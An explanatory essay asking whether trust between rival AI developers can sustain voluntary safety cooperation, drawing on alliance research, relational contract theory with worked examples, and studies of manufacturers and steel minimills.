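# Relational capital between AI developers: can trust sustain cooperation on safety under competition?

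## What is relational capital, and what would it be between AI developers?

Relational capital is the value a firm holds in its relationships, such as those with customers who come back, suppliers who deliver at short notice, and partners who share what they know. Management writers, regional economists and researchers on business alliances use the term in slightly different ways. In alliance research, it means the mutual trust, respect and friendship between people who work at partner firms.

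That last meaning bears on a problem in AI safety. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, compete for customers, staff and investors. They also work together to lower the risks of AI, and "safety cooperation" here covers all such work, from exchanging warnings about attacks to discussing a joint slowdown. Many of their promises to each other are voluntary, so a firm usually can't go to court when a rival breaks one. Could trust between the people involved keep such promises in place while their employers compete, and for how long? No study has measured relational capital between AI developers, so any answer is an inference from other industries.

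### Relationships as an asset

Intellectual capital is the usual name for the intangible resources that can make a company worth far more than its buildings, machines and cash. According to IMD's business-school case study *Skandia Assurance and Financial Services*, the financial services arm of the Swedish insurer Skandia began looking for ways to measure this hidden value in 1991. It published its indicators in supplements to the annual report and created the post of Director of Intellectual Capital.

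In the late 1990s, Leif Edvinsson of Skandia and two practitioners from other companies built a model that divides intellectual capital into three parts. *Intellectual Capital*, an online introduction, describes human capital as the knowledge and skills of individuals, structural capital as what remains when they go home at night, such as databases and business processes, and customer capital as customer relationships, brands and patents. Tallinn University's *Components of Intellectual Capital* calls the third part "relational (customer) capital", a broader term that can also cover relationships with suppliers and partners. The three-part model belongs to the tradition of Edvinsson and Michael Malone's 1997 book on intellectual capital.

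For an AI developer, human capital would be its researchers' skill, structural capital its training code and written test procedures, and relational capital its standing with business customers and chipmakers. Relational capital can also include relationships with rivals. If a developer can count on a competitor's security team to call when it spots an attack, that relationship is valuable even though it doesn't appear on a balance sheet. But treating the relationship as an asset doesn't explain why the competitor would keep calling.

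### Belonging and friendship

Regional economists use culture to help explain why firms in some places innovate more than their size and research budgets would predict. Being near other firms and universities helps, but proximity alone does not explain how knowledge gets from one firm to the next. Capello and Faggian, in *Knowledge, innovation and collective learning*, therefore consider "relational space" alongside physical space. They define relational capital as all the relationships between firms, institutions and people (market dealings and power relations as well as cooperation) that stem from a strong sense of belonging and from the ease with which culturally similar people work together. Knowledge then spreads when workers change employers within the area, when firms deal steadily with local suppliers and customers, and when employees leave to found spin-offs.

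A sense of belonging is hard to observe, so Capello and Faggian looked for indirect signs of it in 217 firms around Milan, Piacenza and the Cadore, such as the share of new staff who came from other local firms. In the journal version, *Collective Learning and Relational Capital in Local Innovation Processes* (2005), they expect the role of relational capital to vary by region, sector and firm, which is a reason to be careful when applying the idea to AI companies. The hiring measure can also mislead, because it is high when engineers keep moving between two employers, even if those employers are hostile to each other.

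In *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances*, Kale, Singh and Perlmutter (2000) define relational capital as the mutual trust, respect and friendship that grows out of close interaction between individuals at allied firms. They studied firms that form alliances to learn from one another while each tries to protect its best know-how. One of their examples is NUMMI, the alliance between General Motors and Toyota. GM wanted to learn Toyota's manufacturing methods, and Toyota wanted to learn how to manage American labour and run a plant in the United States. But Toyota did not want GM to acquire its skill in designing small cars, and GM was just as protective of the way it managed its dealerships.

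Kale and colleagues measured relational capital by asking managers to rate five statements about an alliance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements were that the partners interact closely and personally at multiple levels, and that there is mutual respect, mutual trust, personal friendship and high reciprocity between them. The average score was 4.0, the middle of the scale, so an ordinary alliance is not especially warm. Higher scores went with more learning and, on weaker evidence, with better protection of secrets. A researcher could put almost the same five statements to the safety staff of two AI developers. Both firms would have to answer to show whether the trust was mutual, whereas Kale and colleagues surveyed only one partner in each alliance.

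On the accounting view, a relationship belongs to the firm, which can list it among its assets, whereas on Kale and colleagues' view it is held by particular people, and some of it is presumably lost when they resign. From here on, "relational capital" without further description has Kale and colleagues' meaning. The regional meaning is relevant to whether AI developers share a culture, and the accounting meaning only to cases where a firm weighs what a relationship is worth to it.

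### Two firms that have never dealt with each other

Suppose two AI developers each fear a serious accident at either firm, because it would bring public anger and harsh laws on both. Their staff have never dealt with each other. The firms have a shared interest but no relational capital. Each wants the other to be careful, but its only reason to expect this is a guess that the other is also afraid.

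If two AI developers sign a contract to report accidents to each other within a day, each gains some confidence in the other because a court could enforce the contract. Shared ownership of a joint venture works in a similar way, because a partner that behaves badly risks losing the money it put in. Kale and colleagues, borrowing from the management scholar Ranjay Gulati, would call this deterrence-based trust: confidence that a partner will behave because misbehaviour would bring serious sanctions. Relational capital is closer to what Gulati calls knowledge-based trust, which grows from experience of how a partner behaves.

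Even without a contract, a firm has more reason to trust another that has a reputation across the industry for keeping its word. That evidence is second-hand, and everyone else has it too. Kale and colleagues name reputation and relational capital as separate supports for self-enforcing agreements, which each side keeps without a court because it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. One support can fail without the other, because a firm that cheats its partner in secret keeps its reputation with outsiders, while the partner may well find out and stop trusting it.

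Social capital is harder to separate from relational capital. Robert Putnam, quoted in Harriss (1997), defines it as "features of social organization, such as networks, norms and trust" that help people cooperate for mutual benefit. Putnam was explaining why regional governments performed better in some parts of Italy than in others, so the capital he described belonged to a whole community. If the staff of the two developers had studied at the same universities and assumed that anyone who finds a dangerous flaw should tell whoever it endangers, they would share social capital on the day they first met. But the management scholars Janine Nahapiet and Sumantra Ghoshal distinguish a "relational dimension" of social capital, which Social Capital Research explains as covering trust, obligations, respect and even friendship, nearly the same list as Kale and colleagues give. The difference is mostly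 in scope, because Kale and colleagues start from one pair of firms and the history between them.

Suppose the two firms' security teams have talked every week for two years. Each has given the other some awkward warnings, and neither has leaked one or used it to win a customer. This history is relational capital, and Kale and colleagues describe the result as confidence that no party will exploit the others' vulnerabilities "even if there is an opportunity to do so".

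Relational capital is hard to detect because companies can cooperate without it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced AI systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly embraced it. Shared fear or concern about public opinion would explain their support. Evidence of trust would be a case in which one company could have gained at another's expense and chose not to. Trust between individuals may also fail to bind their employers. Two researchers at rival firms can trust each other completely while their chief executives base their decisions on other considerations.

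### The developers and their ties

As of December 2026, the main frontier developers in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Musk's AI business, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. All five signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The sixth signer, Nvidia, mainly makes AI chips. No Chinese developer signed.

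Several of these companies also meet in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company can qualify by developing frontier models or by deploying them at scale, so members do not necessarily train frontier models themselves.

Whether these companies are "allied" depends on the definition. Kale and colleagues cite Gulati's broad definition, which covers any link that firms set up voluntarily and that involves exchange, sharing or joint development. By that definition, the information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 makes them allies. A stricter definition in the same paper requires partners to acknowledge a high level of mutual dependence, which rival AI developers probably would not do.

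Relational capital forms between pairs of firms. Five developers make ten pairs, and there is no reason to expect them to be alike. A partner can vouch for a third firm, and Kale and colleagues suggest that wider networks grow in this way, but the first ties have to be built directly. The people who build them might be the firms' representatives to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, and Meta's director of AI policy and governance. These are mostly policy posts. Kale and colleagues' survey measures closeness "at multiple levels", so a tie that ran only between policy chiefs would score poorly on it. Researchers and security engineers may have closer ties of their own, which a list of official representatives would not show.

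### Four kinds of safety cooperation

How much trust cooperation requires depends on what a partner could gain by betraying the other. The four kinds of safety cooperation below are listed roughly from the smallest gain to the largest. This order is a judgement about typical cases, and nobody has quantified it.

The first form of cooperation is sharing information about weaknesses in models, attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. A firm cheats by using others' warnings while withholding its own. That saves it some work and perhaps some embarrassment, but it wins few customers. The temptation is greater for what the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page calls "capabilities of concern", such as skill at offensive hacking,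 because a developer that warns its rivals about such a capability in a new model also reveals its own progress.

When developers test each other's models, they give a competitor direct access to their product. A dishonest tester could study what makes the rival's model good instead of what makes it dangerous, or collect the model's answers to train its own. Alliance researchers call this danger a learning race, in which each partner tries to absorb the other's know-how first and then needs the other less. The developer under test could also cheat by handing over a safer version than the one it plans to sell.

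Trust matters more when developers share common standards, because meeting them takes money and time with every new model. A firm that signs up and then skimps saves staff and computing power, and may release its model weeks earlier. The September accord set no dates for its commitments. Stan reports that a later meeting with the White House's AI task force gave the signers until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and another month to put minimum internal standards in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the arrangement as self-regulation, so a company that did the minimum would have little to fear from a court.

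Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further and set up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its model is FINRA, the private body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were already discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared. Relational capital could grow from private talks like these.

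Developers would gain the most from cheating if they had agreed to slow down together. The aim of such an agreement would be pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work advances, as opposed to racing. A developer that secretly kept up its pace while the others held back would gain ground on all of them. Two companies can usefully exchange warnings whatever the rest of the industry does, but if only two slow down, the others are free to overtake them. A slowdown covering the five American developers would need enough trust, or a substitute for it, between all ten pairs, and it would still leave out the developers in China.

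## How can a relationship enforce what a contract cannot?

Suppose two AI developers promise each other not to release a model before properly testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Lawyers drafting this promise as a contract would struggle to define "properly", because adequate testing depends on what the next model can do, which nobody knows when the firms sign. Economists call a contract with gaps like this incomplete, and making it longer does not close them. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) mentions a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union that still had important gaps, which the two sides covered with informal agreements.

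Proving a breach is hard too. A formal contract has to rest on facts that an outsider such as a judge can check afterwards, but the parties often observe much more. An engineer who sits in on a rival's tests may see within an hour that the rival's team isn't making a serious effort, but if the rival's own expert disagreed, a judge would struggle to tell who was right. The contract could instead require something countable, such as 500 hours of testing per model, but a firm that wanted to cheat would then fill those hours with easy tests. *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) includes this weakness in its model, where a contract guarantees only minimal performance, which may be much less than the partner wanted.

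Even a firm that proved a breach of contract might gain little. Courts usually order the party that broke the contract to pay for the damage. If a poorly tested model helped someone shut down hospitals across a country, the damage could exceed everything its developer owned, and most of the victims would have no contract to sue under. The partner firm would be suing a bankrupt company for its small share of the loss. The threat of damages also stops growing once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, because the developer cannot lose more than it has.

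Safety promises such as reporting a break-in within a day or keeping a partner's test results confidential are much easier to write into a contract than promises about care and judgement. Firms need some reason other than the contract to keep those.

### Contracts left in the drawer

Manufacturers did business under incomplete contracts long before economists modelled such contracts. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reports interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and Macaulay warned that the sample might be quite biased.

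Most of the larger companies planned their important deals carefully. For routine orders, though, buyer and seller often sent each other forms with contradictory small print, which neither side read. One packaging maker checked a sample of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that in roughly 60 to 75 per cent of them, depending on the year, the parties had not agreed on terms or had not formed a binding contract.

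When something went wrong, people telephoned each other. As one purchasing agent explained to Macaulay, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelled orders expected to pay only the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. Five of twelve purchasing agents had been in a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides, and none had been through a trial.

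Both sides honored these deals largely because they wanted to keep doing business together. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and each had something to give the other, such as early news of a shortage. A seller that let its customer down lost repeat orders and became a subject of gossip at trade association meetings. A lawsuit usually ended the relationship, and Macaulay observes that even the winner might get "vindication but not much money".

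Macaulay's manufacturers could do without contracts partly because buyers could test most industrial products against a specification, and because a default was rarely a disaster. A buyer could insure against it or order the same part from two suppliers. Macaulay expected firms to want enforceable obligations where a default could do great harm, as when an airline buys aircraft. A promise about dangerous AI is more like that purchase than an order for packaging. On this reasoning, AI developers have more cause than most firms to want a contract, and they would rely on the relationship only because the contract is so hard to write.

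Informal pressure also stops working once a relationship is over. Macaulay notes that perhaps the most common contract case that businesses fought to the appeal courts involved a dealer whose franchise the manufacturer had cancelled. The dealer had no future business with the manufacturer to protect, and so had little reason not to sue.

Macaulay's businesspeople knew each other personally, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter thought that economists made too little of such relationships. In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, Granovetter (1985) argues that economic behaviour is "embedded" in continuing personal relations. He criticises two explanations of why business isn't full of fraud: that clever institutions make cheating unprofitable, and that people have absorbed a general morality. Neither explains why people care so much about whom they deal with. Strangers in a burning theatre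 may trample each other to reach the door, because nobody can be sure that the others will walk. Families in burning houses face the same danger but don't do this.

Granovetter argues that a person's own past dealings with a partner are the best guide to how that partner will behave. The person already has this information, and it is more detailed and reliable than a general reputation. A partner who hopes for more business also has a financial reason to be trustworthy. Over time, the relationship often becomes social too, and people come to expect honesty of each other for reasons that have little to do with money.

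But trust makes cheating more profitable. An embezzler first needs others to trust him with the accounts. Diamond merchants can seal valuable deals with a handshake because their close community watches its members, but Granovetter points out that insiders have still committed well-publicised thefts. A developer that lets a trusted rival test an unreleased model takes the same kind of risk. People who trust each other can also collude against outsiders. Bid rigging, in which supposed competitors secretly arrange who will win a contract, depends on such trust.

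### When keeping a promise pays

Economists have formalized the idea that the hope of future business can sustain an agreement. They call a self-enforcing agreement a relational contract if the value of the future relationship keeps it in force.

Suppose two firms cooperate year after year. Cooperation is worth *c* a year to each firm, and if it collapses each gets only *d* a year. A firm that cheats gains *g* on top of that year's *c*, but its partner never cooperates with it again. Each firm values a payoff next year at δ (delta) times the same payoff this year. If δ is 0.9, 10 next year is worth 9 today, and 10 the year after is worth 8.1.

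Cheating therefore brings *g* now and costs *c* − *d* in every later year. Measured in today's value, those losses are δ(*c* − *d*) for next year, δ²(*c* − *d*) for the year after, and so on without end. The series adds up to [δ/(1−δ)](*c* − *d*), so the firm keeps its promise if

*g* ≤ [δ/(1−δ)](*c* − *d*).

If *g* = 20, *c* = 10 and *d* = 6, a firm that cheats gains 20 at once and loses 4 a year from then on. At δ = 0.9, the fraction δ/(1−δ) is 9, so the lost cooperation is worth 36 and the firm does better by keeping its word. At δ = 0.8, the fraction is 4, so the loss is worth 16 and the firm cheats. Cooperation needs a δ of at least 20/24, or about 0.833.

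Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, write the same condition with an interest rate in place of δ. In the example, the rate has to stay below 20 per cent a year. Large companies can usually borrow for much less, but the rate also has to allow for the chance that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason, such as a takeover or a new chief executive. If a firm discounts money by 5 per cent a year, the relationship needs at least an 87.5 per cent chance of surviving each year.

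A known end date is even worse for cooperation. If both firms know that their cooperation will stop in 2030, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the final year. Each can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in 2029 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present.

Baker and colleagues also use the phrase "relational capital", but they mean the amount a party would lose by breaking its word, which is 36 in the example. A firm could have 36 at stake without any of the trust or friendship that Kale and colleagues mean by the term.

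Gibbons and Henderson show that firms that cannot sustain full cooperation may still sustain partial cooperation. Suppose the two developers only exchange warnings about attacks. This is worth 8 a year to each instead of 10, and a firm that cheats gains 5. At δ = 0.8, the cooperation it would lose is worth 8, more than the gain from cheating, so the warnings continue even though the fuller agreement would fail. Firms can also switch to partial cooperation in a year when cheating is unusually tempting and return to full cooperation later.

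The benefits need not be equal every year. Baker and colleagues interviewed people who design and negotiate alliances, and heard a lot about spillovers, the effects of a joint project on each partner's main business. Suppose a joint testing exercise is worth 2 to each developer, but its results also help one firm's main product by 6 and hurt the other's by 5. Together they gain 5, but the unlucky firm loses 3 overall and would refuse to take part in a one-off deal. In a continuing relationship, it may accept the loss because it expects to be the lucky one on other occasions and doesn't want to risk those future gains.

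All of this assumes that a firm notices within a year when its partner cheats. Suppose instead that cheating stays hidden for two years and brings in 20 each year. At δ = 0.9, the two gains are worth 38 today. The loss of cooperation starts a year later, which reduces its present value to 32.4, so the firm cheats. A relational contract can depend on facts that no court could verify, but the partner has to be able to observe them. Tests that a rival runs in private, on a model no outsider has seen, may not meet even this weaker requirement.

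The firms must also agree on what counts as cheating. Gibbons and Henderson call this the problem of clarity, and separate it from credibility, which is whether anyone believes the promise. When the drug company Merck asked its scientists to behave almost as if they were academics, working out what that meant in practice took many years. Similarly, it is hard for one AI developer to tell whether another dropped a safety test because its staff think the test is obsolete or because they wanted to save a week. If the developer punishes an honest difference of opinion, cooperation can end even though neither firm cheated.

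Even when the condition holds and both sides understand the terms, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If each firm expects the other to cheat, cheating is its best response at any value of δ. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that in laboratory versions of the game, a significant proportion of players always defect, even when the game is likely enough to continue to make cooperation worthwhile. Others cooperate in a game they will play only once, where the calculation gives them no reason to. The firms therefore need some reason to expect each other to cooperate, and a history of kept promises could provide one. The example also holds *g*, *c* and *d* fixed, but competition between the firms can change all of them.

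### Is this trust or calculation?

In the worked example, each firm keeps its promise because it would lose a lot by breaking it, and it expects its partner to keep its promise for the same reason. Neither firm has to like or believe in the other, so some economists think "trust" is the wrong word.

The best-known objection comes from Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*. One of its examples is a loan that the sociologist James Coleman had described as a clear case of trust. A Norwegian shipowner who needed money to pay for repairs at an Amsterdam shipyard telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros, which lent him £200,000 with no contract or paperwork. Williamson replied that the bank knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him. He argued that the loan was a good bet, so adding trust to the explanation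 "merely muddies the waters".

Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, sets out what Williamson thought real trust would require. The person who trusts does not monitor the other, is inclined to forgive, and treats the relationship as all or nothing. Williamson found this in personal life and thought it had no place in commerce. Gibbons and Henderson share some of his unease and would rather call the logic of their own model "assurance", because a player in it keeps a promise only for fear of what would follow from breaking it.

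Granovetter had already criticised Williamson's earlier work for treating the market as a crowd of strangers, when people in different firms often know each other. Ranjay Gulati allows for both motives by distinguishing deterrence-based trust, which is close to Williamson's calculation, from knowledge-based trust, which is not. In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust* (1995), he used data from several industries on alliances made between 1970 and 1989 to argue that repeated alliances between the same partners produce trust. According to Kale and colleagues' summary, he showed that trust lets firms depend less on shared ownership to keep a partner honest.

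This evidence does not settle the argument, because Williamson could accept the study's results and still call the firms' behaviour calculation. Firms that keep forming alliances with each other have learned about their partners, but they probably also expect more business together, which gives them more to lose.

It also matters whether the experience is between the companies or between the people who deal with each other on their behalf. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, examined the two separately among suppliers of two large American carmakers. Trust grew unevenly, with a period of ambivalence early in the relationship, so two AI developers that have been meeting for a year might not trust each other much more than they did at the start.

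Akbar Zaheer, Bill McEvily and Vincenzo Perrone made a related distinction in *Does Trust Matter?* (1998) between trusting a person at another firm and trusting the firm. In their survey of 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment, the two kinds of trust were connected but distinct. A safety researcher at one developer may be sure that her counterpart at another would warn her of a danger, but unsure whether his employer would allow it. Trust in the firm can survive his resignation if it was based on how the firm behaved and not only on him.

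Cohen accepts Williamson's claim that calculative trust is "a contradiction in terms" but denies that this rules out trust in business. He separates the reasons for trusting someone from what trust consists of. A firm may decide to trust a partner after weighing the odds, but the decision counts as trust because the firm then relies on the partner's commitment rather than on penalties or the partner's interest in profit. Cohen concedes that a firm that trusts and a firm that bets look the same from outside, since both do business without a contract.

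A firm that only calculates and a firm that takes its commitment as binding would behave differently if the temptation grew large enough. In the worked example, at δ = 0.9, the calculating firm keeps its promise as long as cheating brings less than 36. If one year offers a gain of 40, it cheats. The committed firm might keep its promise and give up the gain. It is hard to establish whether real companies do this, because outsiders rarely know what a company could have gained by cheating. It is also a lot to ask of executives who answer to investors. For AI developers, the cautious assumption is that a promise is only as strong as the developer's interest in keeping it, and that genuine trust, where it exists, adds a margin of unknown size.

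### Do contracts support trust or crowd it out?

Most firms that rely on a relationship also have some sort of contract, and a contract can change the relationship. Among Macaulay's interviewees, lawyers and financial controllers tended to favour detailed contracts. Some businesspeople objected that a partner who has to sign one will take the request as a sign of distrust and do only what the contract requires.

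In economic theory, a formal contract can either strengthen or weaken an informal agreement. *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) looks back on work that began with a case study of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer. Lincoln paid its workers a fixed rate for each piece they made, which a court could enforce. It also paid a bonus for dependability, quality, ideas and cooperation, which are much harder to measure, and the company chose the size of that bonus. Each form of pay made up for a weakness in the other. The piece rate alone would have encouraged fast, careless work, and a large discretionary bonus would have tempted the company not to pay it.

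Two AI developers could likewise use a contract for promises a court can check, such as deadlines for reporting accidents, and rely on their relationship for promises about the quality of their testing.

But a contract also gives the firms something to fall back on if the relationship fails, and this makes cheating less costly. Suppose that in the worked example a contract fines a firm 8 for cheating, which reduces the gain from 20 to 12. Suppose also that the firms can go on using the contract after they have stopped trusting each other, so that each then gets 8 a year instead of 6. The lowest δ at which cooperation survives is *g*/(*g* + *c* − *d*), which gives:

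| Arrangement | Gain from cheating (*g*) | Yearly loss afterwards (*c* − *d*) | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 4 | 0.833 |
| Fine only | 12 | 4 | 0.750 |
| Better fallback only | 20 | 2 | 0.909 |
| Fine and better fallback | 12 | 2 | 0.857 |

Together, the two effects make cooperation slightly harder to sustain than it would be with no contract. Gibbons and colleagues show that a mediocre formal arrangement can be just good enough to make any relational contract unworkable. The parties might then be better off without the formal option.

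The two best-known empirical studies, both from 2002, reached different conclusions. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger analysed survey data on companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also relied more on openness, trust and cooperation with the supplier, and using both was associated with better performance. This evidence suggests that contracts and trust support each other.

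Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan ran two laboratory experiments for *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*. Binding contracts got people to cooperate, but participants tended to attribute their partner's good behaviour to the contract rather than the partner. They learned little about whether the partner would behave well without one, so trust had less chance to develop. Non-binding contracts were a better basis for trust, because a person who keeps a promise that nobody can enforce gives others a reason to think well of them.

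Neither study closely resembles the situation of rival AI developers. Poppo and Zenger's firms were customers and suppliers, and a survey taken at one time can't show that contracts caused trust, because companies may put more effort into both when a deal is important. The experiments can show cause and effect, but the participants did not have years of shared history or an employer to answer to.

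The findings are compatible if a contract's effect on trust depends on how much it leaves to goodwill. Even the most customised contracts in Poppo and Zenger's study left plenty to goodwill, so a supplier had chances to show good faith. A binding contract that settles the whole exchange gives a partner no such chance. If that reading is right, two developers who want to build trust should put deadlines and confidentiality into an enforceable contract, and also make each other some promises that are not legally enforceable.

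## What is the evidence that trust lets firms both share and protect knowledge?

Suppose two AI developers agree to compare how they test models for skill at cyberattacks. To learn much, each firm's engineers have to watch the other's at work, ask why they chose one test over another and see which attempts failed. But the visitors may also pick up secrets, such as how the host trained its new model or when it plans to release the model. If the host only shows them slides in a meeting room, its secrets are safer but the visitors learn little.

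Kale and colleagues explain this dilemma by separating information, which people can write down, from know-how, which they mostly pass on through close contact. They expected relational capital to help firms learn, because people who know each other find out who has the expertise and are less afraid of being open. They also expected it to protect secrets, because allied firms often agree, sometimes informally, on what is off-limits, and people who trust and respect each other should be less inclined to break such an agreement. Most earlier researchers had assumed that a firm could have more learning or more protection, but not both.

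### A survey of 212 alliances

Kale and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 592 American companies with annual sales above $50 million, in industries where alliances are common, such as pharmaceuticals, computers and telecommunications. An executive at each company picked one alliance and usually passed the questionnaire to a manager who worked on that alliance. The researchers received 278 replies, of which 212 were complete. The companies that replied were about the same size as those that did not.

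The managers rated eleven more statements on the same 1-to-7 scale as the five about relational capital. Three covered learning, for example whether the company had acquired a critical skill from its partner. Two covered protection, namely whether the company had been able to protect its core capabilities and whether it had kept its "crown jewels" from the partner. The other six described how the partners handled conflict, such as whether they had an explicit way to resolve disputes and solved problems jointly.

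The researchers then ran regressions, which estimate how much an outcome varies between alliances that differ in one respect but are alike in the other respects included in the regression. They ran each regression twice, adding controls for other features of the alliance the second time.

| | Learning | Learning, with controls | Protection | Protection, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for relational capital | 0.432 | 0.498 | 0.401 | 0.328 |
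| Coefficient for joint handling of conflict | 0.374 | 0.335 | 0.186 | 0.184 |
| Share of variation explained | 59% | 65% | 32% | 35% |
| Number of alliances | 212 | 178 | 200 | 178 |

The coefficient of 0.432 means that if two alliances handle conflict equally well but one scores a point higher on relational capital, the regression predicts that its manager will rate learning about 0.43 points higher. For a three-point gap, the predicted difference is 1.3 points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. (Kale and colleagues do not say whether the coefficients are in points or standard deviations, but it matters little because answers on the different scales were spread about equally widely.) Because the coefficient compares different alliances, it doesn't show that a company would learn more if it raised trust in an existing one.

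The controls included shared nationality, previous alliances between the partners and equity (shared ownership). None of these three had a significant effect of its own on learning or protection. This surprised Kale and colleagues, because earlier research had stressed equity and previous alliances. Previous alliances may help by building trust, which would leave them little to explain in a regression that already includes trust. The study could also have missed a modest effect because its sample was small. The result suggests that repeated agreements between AI developers would achieve little unless their staff came to trust each other.

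### Did trust keep the secrets safe?

The evidence on protection is weaker than it appears in the table. Kale and colleagues also fitted a structural model that estimated learning and protection together and allowed for the possibility that handling conflict well builds relational capital. In this model, relational capital still had a strong link with learning (0.607), but its link with protection fell to 0.130 and was no longer significant, since chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 13 times in 100 if there were no real one. Joint handling of conflict did have a significant link with protection (0.332).

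In the paper's simple correlations, too, protection is more closely related to conflict handling (0.56) than to relational capital (0.45). The correlation between conflict handling and relational capital is 0.67. A regression based on these three numbers alone would give relational capital a weight of about 0.14 and conflict handling about 0.47. The published regression gives nearly the reverse, 0.401 for relational capital and 0.186 for conflict handling. Kale and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and differences in which managers answered which questions might account for part of it. The safest reading is that partners who deal with conflict together report keeping their secrets, and that any further benefit from trust is uncertain. Two AI developers might therefore want to agree in advance on what an engineer should do when a visitor asks about something off-limits, instead of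 relying on the visitor's goodwill.

Another weakness is that the same manager rated both the trust in an alliance and its results, so a manager who liked the partner's staff may have given high marks for everything. The ratings of protection are especially doubtful, because a company may not know that its partner has taken a secret, and a manager who trusts the partner has less reason to check. The survey can't distinguish a theft that nobody noticed from successful protection. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that objective measures would help, and point to a study that traced learning through the patents that allied firms cited.

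The survey also collected all its answers at one time, so it can't show whether trust or learning came first. Trust may have helped the companies learn, but managers may equally have come to trust partners who taught them a lot and stole nothing. Executives also chose which alliance to report on, and few are likely to have picked one that ended in betrayal, so the survey probably underrepresents companies that trusted a partner and regretted it.

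For AI developers, the largest gap in this evidence is that Kale and colleagues did not separate alliances between rivals from other alliances. A partner in a different business has less use for a company's secrets, so trusting it is less risky. *Competition, formal governance and trust in alliances* provides some laboratory evidence on competing partners. In its experiment with 1,009 simulated alliances, trust complemented formal rules, especially when competition was high, but the participants had no trade secrets to lose.

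### Steelmakers who helped their competitors

American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore, provide more direct evidence about rival firms. By the 1980s the United States had about 40 producers, many of which competed for the same customers. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 of these firms, mostly by telephone. They were the four largest producers, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which other firms had named as an exception.

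All of the minimills except Quanex said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent their own staff to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment. Much of the know-how minimills developed consisted of small improvements, such as a modified roller that could make a better steel shape.

Engineers who had met at conferences and elsewhere did the trading. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone at another firm who might have solved it. The person who took the call judged how much the answer mattered to their own firm's competitive position. They refused if it was vital, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to be able to return the favour. Nobody kept accounts, but people felt a strong obligation to reciprocate. How much Bayou Steel shared depended on "what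 the other guy knows".

The engineers sometimes misjudged what their knowledge was worth. One minimill was the only one able to roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. (A ton of ordinary wire rod cost a minimill about $284 to make in 1981.) It kept the method secret for several years. Then its production staff apparently explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

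Von Hippel used a model to work out when such trading benefits both firms. Suppose each of two firms has one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth *v* to a firm even if its rival has it too, and an extra *e* if the rival does not. If both firms share, each has two pieces that its rival also has, worth 2*v*. If neither shares, each has one piece that its rival lacks, worth *v* + *e*. Sharing is therefore better for both when *v* is larger than *e*.

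With *v* = 10 and *e* = 4, each firm gets 20 from sharing and 14 from secrecy. With *e* = 15, secrecy brings 25 and sharing only 20, so neither firm should trade. Even when sharing is better for both, a firm does best in the short run by taking its rival's know-how and giving nothing back. It then gets 2*v* + *e*, and the rival gets only *v*.

If the firms face the same choice every year, and a firm that cheats never gets help again, the condition for a self-enforcing agreement applies. A cheating firm gains *e* at once and loses *v* − *e* in every later year, so the condition simplifies to *e* ≤ δ*v*, where δ is again the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9 and *v* = 10, trading can continue as long as exclusive possession adds no more than 9.

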